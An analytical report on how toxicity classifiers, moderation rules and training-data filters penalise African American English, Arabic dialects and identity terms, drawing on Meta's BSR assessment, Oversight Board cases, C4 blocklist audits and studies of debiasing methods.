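|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech | Yes | No |
| Detection of suspected violations before a user report | Significantly higher | Lower |
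| Wrongful removals per user | More | Fewer |
| Missed violations | Some | More |
| Reviewers | May not have known the post's dialect | Fluent and familiar with the context, but too few |

Meta's uneven use of classifiers helps explain why it removed harmless Arabic posts and left up hostile Hebrew ones. It scanned Arabic posts automatically for hostile speech, which gave it more chances to remove harmless ones. It had no comparable tool for Hebrew, so it relied more on people, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the conflict. Hebrew speakers were therefore less exposed to mistaken automated flags, but people attacked in Hebrew posts had less protection. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly removed content from Israeli accounts and missed Arabic posts inciting violence against Israelis.

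BSR suspected that dialect contributed to the wrongful removals. Arabic vocabulary differs between countries, so a reviewer who understands one dialect may misread another. BSR thought Meta might not have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who knew Palestinian Arabic. It also thought the classifiers were probably less accurate on that dialect, because it is less common and the training labels probably repeated reviewers' mistakes. These explanations are informed, but they do not come from a published test.

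BSR adjusted its comparison of wrongful removals for the number of users but had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. If Arabic speakers were posting more about the conflict, they could have lost more harmless posts per user even if the classifiers were equally accurate. BSR also judged the internal data it had seen too unreliable to publish in detail, so outsiders can't examine how large the difference was.

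Several of the problems did not involve a classifier. A contractor's employee added "#AlAqsa" to a list of blocked hashtags after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. During the worst days, cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

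Meta's terrorism rules also had unequal effects. They draw on American lists that focus disproportionately on Muslim individuals and organisations. Hamas also governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the rules while discussing their own politicians. Breaking these rules carried especially heavy penalties, so each mistaken removal did more harm.

BSR found unintentional bias in Meta's policies and practices but no evidence of intentional bias. A joint statement by rights organisations, published by Human Rights Watch (2022), welcomed the assessment but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians constant and deliberate. BSR had more access to Meta than these organisations did, but Meta paid for the assessment.

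Meta accepted most of the 21 recommendations at least in part. In its final update, Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024, three and a half years after the conflict, it had begun detecting Arabic dialects and sending posts to the reviewers most likely to understand them. The company expects this to reduce errors, particularly for severe violations, but gives no figures.

Meta made less progress on the abuse it missed. BSR could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021, because Meta recorded how severe hate speech was but not whom it targeted. BSR recommended tracking attacks by target, but Meta dropped the idea in 2025, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without this data, even Meta may find it hard to tell whether it protects some groups less than others.

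### Reclaimed slurs and dialect reviewers

Reviewers who speak a post's language can still make the wrong decision about it. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. In November 2021, the account posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men, including "zamel", "foufou" and "tante". The caption said the author did not condone the insults and wanted to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

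Meta's rules allowed the post, because they made exceptions for people who discuss slurs, condemn them or use them in an empowering way. Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, nevertheless reached conflicting decisions:

1. The first reviewed a report of nudity or sexual activity and left the post up.
2. The second reviewed a report of sexual solicitation and removed the post as hate speech.
3. The third restored it after the author appealed.
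4. The fourth removed it again after another user reported it as hate speech.
5. The fifth rejected the author's second appeal.

Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the case and asked for another review. The Board points out that employees are less likely to notice mistakes involving languages or communities that few of them know. Meta could not explain the three wrong decisions because it did not require moderators to record their reasons.

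User reports and human moderators caused these removals, so the removals are not evidence of a biased classifier. But they show that people can make the same mistake as the tools tested on reclaimed slurs, even when an author states their intention.

The moderators worked from English instructions and lists of slurs for particular markets, which Meta defines by country and by language or dialect. After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed one of the words and removed it from the Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. Keeping it there makes sense if the word is a slur mainly in that region, but the Board could not determine whether Meta applied regional entries only to posts from that region or to all posts.

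The Board recommended regularly consulting the minorities whom slurs target and translating the instructions into the dialects that moderators use. Neither step would have been enough on its own here. The exception was already written down and the moderators knew the language, but they also needed to recognise when it applied.

Later cases suggest the problem extends beyond Arabic. In one, the Oversight Board found that Meta had failed to recognise an empowering use of a slur by an LGBTQ education account, even though the account was eligible for extra review. Gay Sonoma, a local website, reports a similar decision on a Brazilian post that used "sapatão", a reclaimed word for lesbians. The Board criticised Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception. The Board chooses its cases partly for their importance, so the decisions can't show how common these mistakes are.

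### Maghrebi Arabic

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, has studied how speakers of Maghrebi Arabic experience moderation on several platforms. About 100 million people speak this group of dialects, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025). The main report is Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024). Thakur's summary, *New CDT research report*, identifies poor training data and a lack of diversity on language-technology teams as causes of inaccurate automated moderation.

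The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) later compared these dialects with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, using interviews with social media users, digital rights advocates and others. It calls them all "low resource", meaning developers have too little suitable text to train accurate models. Unlike AAE, Maghrebi Arabic may need more training examples before better labels can help.

Some users who believe moderation is politically biased use "algospeak", altering words so that algorithms won't recognise them. Black users in the United States have used similar methods, including slang and emojis, according to Haimson and colleagues. Altered spellings can keep a post online, but they make it harder to find and understand. Users may also decide not to post at all, and a count of wrongful removals doesn't include either effect.

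Maghrebi users also report posts en masse because they find the ordinary reporting system ineffective. Mass reporting can draw attention to abuse that a classifier has missed, but it can also be used against a minority. The user who posted about reclaimed Arabic words said that homophobic users had targeted the account with mass reports.

### The meanings of "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" shows how a rule can fail even if a classifier applies it correctly. English speakers usually translate it as "martyr". Arabic speakers use it for people who die while performing a religious duty or serving their country, and for victims of accidents, violence or natural disasters. It can also mean "witness", and it is a first name and a surname. Many other languages have borrowed the word. Terrorist groups use it to praise members who die committing attacks.

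Meta keeps a list of dangerous organisations and individuals and used to prohibit praise of them. It treated "shaheed" as praise whenever the word referred to someone on the list, even in news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation, but allowed it in other contexts. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

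The Board gives examples of how the rule worked.

| Post | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| A government press release announces the death of a listed person, using "shaheed" as a title | Removed |
| A human rights defender calls a listed person "shaheed" while condemning the state for executing him | Removed |
| A resident complains about a road named after a listed person, with "shaheed" in its name | Removed |
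| A family calls a relative killed by terrorists "shaheed" and condemns the attackers, who are on the list | Allowed, but at risk of mistaken removal |

Any of these posts could be written without praising violence, but a classifier that removed the first three would be enforcing the rule correctly, so they would not count as false positives or wrongful removals. A classifier can therefore have a low error rate and still remove a great deal of harmless speech.

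The family's post calls the victim "shaheed" and names a listed person as the killer. A program that only looks for the word and a listed name in the same text will find both, but it can't tell who "shaheed" refers to. A moderator who is used to treating the combination as forbidden may also miss the distinction.

After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, the Board commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or organisation. The sample contained only posts that Meta had left up, so it can't show how many removed posts praised terrorists.

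Meta had defended its rule as a safety measure, since judging people's intentions across billions of posts is difficult, but it acknowledged that the rule removed speech that posed no risk, particularly in Arabic. The company had begun reconsidering the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement.

The Board recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had listed. Meta had proposed six signals. The Board rejected references to military language and to the destruction of property as too broad, and it thought a separate signal for calls to violence was unnecessary because another policy already prohibited them.

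Signals of violence can mislead too. A news report on a militant's death may well include a photograph of him with a gun. The Board therefore wanted reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to remain exempt even in posts that contained such a signal. Deciding whether a post qualifies is the hardest judgement, and it requires a reviewer or a model that can understand the whole post.

A minority of the Board disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups use the word to glorify killers, which may help them recruit. Others thought too little was known about the harm or the number of mistaken removals to justify a looser rule. The majority answered that Meta would still remove open praise and incitement, and that the damage to ordinary speech was clear.

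Meta tested the narrower rule on real posts from markets where the word is common. In July 2024, it reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and it committed to adopting the recommendation in full.

### From biased classifiers to lost speech

The evidence is strong for some steps between a biased classifier and a lost post, but weak for others.

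| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier over-flags a dialect | Many tests on AAE, but no published test of Meta's own classifiers on it | Inferred for Meta |
| A flag leads to removal, demotion or review | Meta's descriptions of its system | Documented |
| Reviewers uphold a mistaken flag | Oversight Board cases show reviewers making such mistakes, though after user reports | Inferred for classifier flags |
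| A group loses more posts or accounts | Surveys of Black and transgender Americans, BSR's work on Arabic | Documented, but the size is uncertain |
| Dialect causes the difference | BSR's explanation for Palestinian Arabic | Inferred |

The last step is especially uncertain for AAE. A platform using a classifier with a large dialect penalty would probably wrongly remove more AAE posts, but public evidence doesn't establish how large the penalty is in Meta's systems or how many mistakes its reviewers correct.

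Researchers could answer both questions with a random sample of removed posts, which only Meta has the records to draw. People who know each dialect would judge whether the posts broke the rules, and Meta would supply a record of whether a classifier or a person made each decision. Measuring missed abuse would require a second sample of posts left online.

### Less automation, then more advanced models

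In January 2025, Meta said it would require greater confidence before removing a post and would focus automated scanning on severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user to report the post. Meta presented these changes as a way to make fewer mistakes, while also loosening its rules on topics such as immigration and gender.

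The change probably affects these groups differently. Fewer automated searches for slurs and insults should mean fewer mistaken flags on AAE and reclaimed slurs. Arabic speakers benefit less because posts about terrorism are still scanned automatically. Waiting for reports also gives more influence to users who organise against a minority and leaves abuse online when its targets don't report it. Without error rates for each group, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

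In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI models for enforcement. The Oversight Board welcomed possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also warned that language models can be biased, generate false information, and misinterpret sarcasm, humour and coded language. It asked for independent oversight of the transition and for data on performance.

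A model that can follow context might recognise that a road complaint containing "shaheed" is harmless, but it would still remove the complaint if the policy required it. A model that associates a dialect with hostility could repeat that mistake on far more posts than any one reviewer sees.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research on how platforms should use large language models. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system. It asked the public for ways to audit the system and for evidence on its likely weaknesses, including in languages with little training data. The Board had not published findings at that point. Its access is confidential, so the research may not lead to public error rates for Arabic dialects or AAE.

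## Filtering the training text of language models

The language models that platforms are adopting as moderators were trained largely on web pages. Before training, developers often delete text from those pages that word lists and toxicity classifiers flag. The model therefore trains on less text in any dialect, or about any group, that these filters flag too often, although the original posts stay online.

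### The C4 blocklist

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, consists of English pages from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Google used it to train its T5 model. C4's builders dropped every page containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex", "porn" and slurs such as "n\*gga".

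*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, cutting the corpus from 395 to 365 million pages and from 198 to 156 billion words. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 words, against 430 for the rest. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, so a medical article is at greater risk of removal than a short advertisement. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic, only 16 clusters, holding 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, health, law and politics.

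Blodgett and colleagues' model was used to infer each page's dialect, taking whichever of the four categories scored highest. The blocklist had removed 42 per cent of the African American English pages and 32 per cent of the Hispanic-aligned pages, but only 6.2 per cent of the white-aligned pages.

They also tested 22 groups of identity terms, comparing how often each occurred on removed pages with what chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the strongest link with removal. In a hand check of 50 pages, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the 50 pages were the kind the list was meant to catch.

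The 42 per cent figure is uncertain because the dialect model was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of AAE to judge 1,054 C4 pages that the model had classed as AAE. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of pages with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23 per cent of those with scores above 0.9. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The audit therefore measured the removal of pages with AAE-like vocabulary, and the removal rate for real AAE could be higher or lower.

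A separate program searched for AAE grammatical constructions, such as habitual "be", and found each one less often after the blocklist was applied. This suggests that the blocklist removed real AAE, although removing longer pages would make any construction rarer.

The blocklist only partly explains why AAE is scarce in C4. By Deas and colleagues' counts, AAE-like pages make up 0.08 per cent of the corpus and would have made up only 0.11 per cent without the list.

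### What the model loses

Researchers measure how well a model predicts a kind of text by its perplexity:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. A model that always gave the next word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better. In practice, models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

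In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained one model on C4 and three more on versions without the pages that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cut-offs kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the pages. The model trained on unfiltered C4 already had a higher loss on AAE tweets (5.53) than on white-aligned ones (4.77), equivalent to perplexities of about 252 and 118. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE tweets. It also created a gap in loss between sentences about actresses and sentences about actors, which the original model had predicted equally well.

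Having less data explains some of the damage, but the damage was uneven. With the strictest filter, perplexity rose by about 19 per cent on the pages Perspective scored lowest and about 146 per cent on those it scored highest. AAE tweets tend to get higher scores, so a model trained on the filtered text becomes worse at modelling AAE as well as abusive language.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making an already trained model, OpenAI's GPT-2, less toxic. One trained it further on non-toxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered its word choices during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier scored as least toxic. The test included AAE tweets paired with versions of the same content in white-aligned English, so a difference in subject matter can't explain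 the gap between dialects.

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest tested setting.

The damage happens in steps:

1. The classifier learns from data in which AAE and identity terms are too often labelled toxic, so it scores harmless examples too high.
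2. A filter with one cut-off for all text then deletes a larger share of those examples.
3. The model sees the dialect's words in fewer contexts and gives them lower probabilities, which raises perplexity.
4. Steering can do similar harm without deleting anything, by lowering the probability of words the model already knows.

GeDi shows why stronger steering widens the gap. In simplified form, it calculates

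new probability ∝ old probability × (estimated chance that the text is non-toxic)^ω

where ω sets the strength. Suppose an AAE word and a standard one are equally likely, but the estimated chance is 0.5 with the first and 0.9 with the second. At ω = 1, the AAE word becomes 1.8 times less likely than the other. At ω = 10, it becomes about 360 times less likely.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the steered models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with GPT-2's. The steered models' continuations were less toxic, but those of AAE prompts were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style. The workers preferred GeDi's version for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones.

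The researchers attribute the gap to biased toxicity labels, but they did not repeat the experiment with a less biased classifier. All four methods also relied on data from news comments. AAE tweets probably differ more from those comments than white-aligned tweets do, which could explain some of the gap.

Perplexity can also fail to reveal bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that when a filter discards finished outputs, the loss per word rises by at most −ln(a) ÷ n, where a is the smallest share of outputs the filter accepts and n is the number of words in the text. A filter that rejected half of all outputs, including every one about women, would add at most 0.007 to the loss per word on 100-word texts.

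### Filters in use since 2025

Developers still use both word lists and classifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers removed pages with banned words in their web addresses. *Apertus* (2025) describes another open model, whose developers removed the 5 per cent of documents in each language that a classifier scored most toxic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of "not safe for work" text. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a data-preparation tool that uses Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, to screen examples for later stages of training.

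Like Meta's overall removal rate, a figure such as 5 per cent can hide a much higher rate for one dialect. Many developers disclose even less. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They name one corpus, Dolma, as an exception because its toxicity filter was tested on different varieties of English. According to *Dolma* (2024), the test covered English from different countries, so it can miss a penalty on AAE.

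Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
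| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Perspective, score of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed women nearly twice as often as men. Pornography explains part of this gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women that the blocklist and the toxicity classifiers removed.

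Quality classifiers, which keep pages resembling a trusted source, removed far more text than any toxicity filter. They were also poor at finding abuse. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept about 90 per cent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 85 per cent of all sentences.

Quality classifiers may matter more for AAE too. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on pages from a large web collection, and 13 scored AAE pages lower than white-aligned ones. They selected the pages with the same dialect model, using a cut-off of 0.8, but their annotators had found AAE in less than a third of the C4 pages that met this cut-off. The result is therefore stronger evidence about web pages with AAE-like vocabulary than about AAE itself. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of spoken AAE over tweets and lyrics, but these transcripts are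 rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in a corpus more than filtering does.

Identity terms also remain a problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The C4 blocklist had flagged 77 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. Three guard models also flagged the transgender sentences more often, so filters could remove such text before training and guard models could block a model's answers afterwards.

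Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that had been filtered out. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the rate for all filtered-out text could be lower. The filters also missed harmful text, as one guard model detected toxic or demeaning content in 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed.

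None of these audits trained a model, so they can't show whether current filters still cause perplexity gaps like those reported in 2021. Törnberg found that 18 of 19 recent models labeled AAE messages toxic more often. Filtering could explain this, but so could biased labels or stereotypes in the remaining text.

### The case for filtering

Developers filter training text automatically because a model trained on abuse will produce it, and web corpora are too large to check by hand. Welbl and colleagues had a model write 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. With the strictest filter, the chance that Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic fell from 44 to 17 per cent. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that later safety training mostly hides what a model has learned, and that users can often bring it back.

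Speakers of AAE benefit too. The table gives results for tweets used as prompts.

| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a toxic continuation (Perspective) | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| | Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| Average toxicity (human raters, 0 to 1) | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's scores still suggested a gap between the dialects, but the human raters found no clear difference. A developer who relied on Perspective alone might filter the training text more strictly to close that gap.

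Welbl and colleagues also argue that a language model shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even those that members of a group can use safely, because it has no identity. This is a reasonable limit on a model's output, but it doesn't justify filtering harmless uses of slurs out of the training text, since a model needs those examples to recognise such uses.

Filtering can even reduce protection from abuse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. A moderation tool built on such a model could miss more attacks on the groups that filtering was meant to protect.

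### Labelling or keeping toxic text

Developers can instead leave toxic text in the corpus and mark it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special tag into harmful passages during training, then had the model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. They also used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, turning one that showed a postcard of a lynching, for example, into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Together with filtering and training in refusals, these measures cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent.

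Tagging preserves the text, so it should do less damage to a model's understanding of AAE. But if the classifier used for tagging marks harmless AAE as unsafe, the model will learn to associate the dialect with unsafe text and avoid it when writing. Rewriting could be worse for AAE, because the language model that rewrites the text may turn it into standard English.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. Small models were trained on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. With 10 per cent from 4chan, the model's average toxicity on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But weakly steering its internal activity away from toxicity lowered the score to 16, compared with 36 for the C4-only model steered equally hard. General prediction was nearly as good, with a loss of 2.65 against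 2.63. This is probably because a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering disturbs everything else less.

This experiment didn't test dialect, and Perspective supplied the toxicity scores. 4chan posts also don't replace the AAE that the blocklist removed from C4. If a model learned about toxicity from 4chan but its training data contained almost no AAE, steering might still fail to separate AAE from toxicity.

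Developers can also make filtering reversible by keeping the text they remove. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus whose builders moved 2.9 million high-toxicity documents into a separate public file. Outsiders can check that file for harmless dialect, which they couldn't do if the builders had discarded it.

The performance argument for strict filters may also weaken. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered web text gave the lowest loss of all the datasets tested once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The experiment measured how well models predicted text and did not measure safety, so a developer who trained on unfiltered text would still need another way to control what the model writes.

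## Attempts to remove the dialect penalty

Researchers have tried to remove the dialect penalty at every stage of building a classifier, from the training examples to the decision threshold. The gains on real tweets have been modest. Even a method that corrected training labels cut the false positive rate on AAE by only a quarter. Most of these results also depend on the labels that introduced the penalty.

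### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

A classifier that has no information about a dialect can't penalise it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to achieve this with adversarial training, which sets one model against another. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, its internal representation. A toxicity classifier and a second model, the adversary, each make a prediction from that list alone. Training has four steps:

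1. Train the encoder and the toxicity classifier together in the usual way. The representation then contains whatever helps to predict the labels, including signs of dialect.
2. Train the adversary to predict from the representation whether a tweet is in AAE.
3. Adjust the encoder and the toxicity classifier so that toxicity is still predictable but the adversary can only guess.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 for ten rounds.

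In step 3, training minimises

loss = α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's prediction from 0.5)

A prediction of 0.5 means that the adversary can't detect the dialect. The researchers set α to 0.05, which puts 95 per cent of the weight on hiding the dialect. Much larger values caused overfitting, and values near zero ruined toxicity detection.

They tested the method on AAE tweets from the 2017 and Founta collections. They also used 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE corpus, assuming that all 20,000 were harmless. The table gives false positive rates on AAE.

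| Training data | Test tweets | Wrong label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | Abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| | | Hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| | Assumed harmless | Abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| | | Hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 2017 | 2017 | Offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| | | Hate speech | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| | Assumed harmless | Offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| | | Hate speech | 0.3% | 0.8% |

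Accuracy fell from 81.2 to 80.3 per cent on the Founta collection and from 91.9 to 90.7 per cent on the 2017 collection. In one tweet from the Founta data, the writer was "dirty as hell" and needed "dat shower and dem calories". The old classifier labelled the tweet abusive, but the new one correctly did not.

With the 2017 data, the method raised the false positive rate on AAE tweets from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97 per cent of the AAE test tweets harmful, which left only 49 harmless ones. The rise therefore amounts to about two tweets. But the rates also rose on the 20,000 other tweets, so the small test set can't be the whole explanation. The training data probably contributed, because it also has very few harmless AAE tweets from which a classifier could learn the difference between dialect and harm.

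Even in the better case, the encoder only partly hid the dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and when training continued too long, toxicity detection collapsed. Xia and colleagues also report false positive rates only for AAE. Without the rates for white-aligned English, readers can't tell whether the gap between the dialects narrowed or the classifier just flagged less text overall.

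Chance in training may also account for some of the gain. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) retrained toxicity classifiers with different random starting points. They compared texts that mention religion with texts that don't, and defined the gap as either the difference in false positive rates or the difference in the share of toxic texts caught, whichever was larger. For one large model, the gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across these runs, while accuracy barely changed. A gain of two or three points from one training run is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

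### Filtering examples and correcting labels

Other methods change the training data. Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several of these in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using the Founta dataset with spam removed and the "abusive" and "hateful" labels merged into "toxic".

Two of the methods, AFLite and DataMaps, keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers and discards the tweets that most of them get right, since an easy tweet may contain a misleading shortcut. DataMaps trains a model once and records its confidence in each tweet's label during training. Researchers can then keep only the tweets for which confidence stayed low ("hard"), varied ("ambiguous") or stayed high ("easy").

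A third method keeps all the tweets but trains two models together, a main model and one whose only input is the dialect scores. The main model gains little from learning what the dialect scores already predict, so it should rely on other evidence. The researchers discard the dialect model after training.

Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They gave the language model GPT-3 four AAE sentences paired with white-aligned versions, then had it translate the AAE tweets. If a classifier rated the translation of a tweet labelled toxic as harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and lost its toxic label. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12 per cent.

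The last three columns of the table come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training data or method | Correlation between AAE and "toxic" in the data | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, African American users | Flagged, white users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Paired with dialect model | Unchanged | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
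| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 1.80 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 1.94 |
| Corrected labels | 0.35 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Training only on the hard tweets weakened the link between AAE and toxicity more than correcting labels did. But it also produced more false positives than correcting labels, and a wider racial gap than training on the original data. Filtering the tweets with AFLite narrowed the racial gap no more than discarding two-thirds of them at random.

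The general debiasing methods were developed for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In those tasks, each question has one correct answer, and models learn shortcuts from accidental patterns in how people wrote the questions. When annotators misread African American English (AAE), however, the labels are wrong. Filtering can remove some of the mislabelled tweets, but it does not correct the rest. It may even favour mislabelled tweets, because it tends to keep examples that are hard to predict, and a wrong label is hard to predict.

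Re-weighting and resampling are both limited by their dependence on the training set. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) describes a method that gives some training examples more weight than others, and *Differential Tweetment* (2021) adapts a method that changes which examples enter training. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025; written in 2020) found that the success of simple debiasing techniques depended heavily on how the training set was built.

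Correcting labels by translation can introduce new errors. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the 954 label changes and agreed with 84 per cent. At that rate, about 150 of all the changes were wrong, and each would train the classifier to treat toxic text as harmless. A translation may soften a real insult, and GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice. They recommend translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE.

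None of the repairs reduced under-protection much. All the models did poorly on a test by other researchers, in which the toxic sentences contained almost no swear words.

### Recognising the dialect

The opposite approach is to detect AAE and treat it differently. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) combines three models. A general BERT classifier first labels each tweet. If the label is toxic, Blodgett and colleagues' model estimates the tweet's dialect. Tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.6 then go to a specialised classifier, whose label is final. The researchers built this classifier by training BERT to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets, then training it on the AAE tweets in the labelled collections.

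The specialised classifier can remove a "toxic" label but never add one, so the ensemble cannot produce more false positives or fewer misses than the general classifier alone.

On the Founta collection, the false positive rate on AAE fell from 22.9 to 18.3 per cent, the miss rate rose from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed at 94.3 per cent. But the test set had only 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement averages less than one tweet per training run. On a larger set combining four collections, the ensemble still flagged AAE tweets 2.78 times as often as standard English ones, compared with 2.85 for BERT alone. MinDiff, a method that penalises differences between the two dialects' scores during training, did much worse and cut accuracy on that set from 91.5 to 63.2 per cent.

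The trade-off was much worse for hate speech. On data labelled only for hate, the ensemble reduced false positives on AAE from 3.5 to 0.8 per cent but missed 80 per cent of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, up from 52 per cent.

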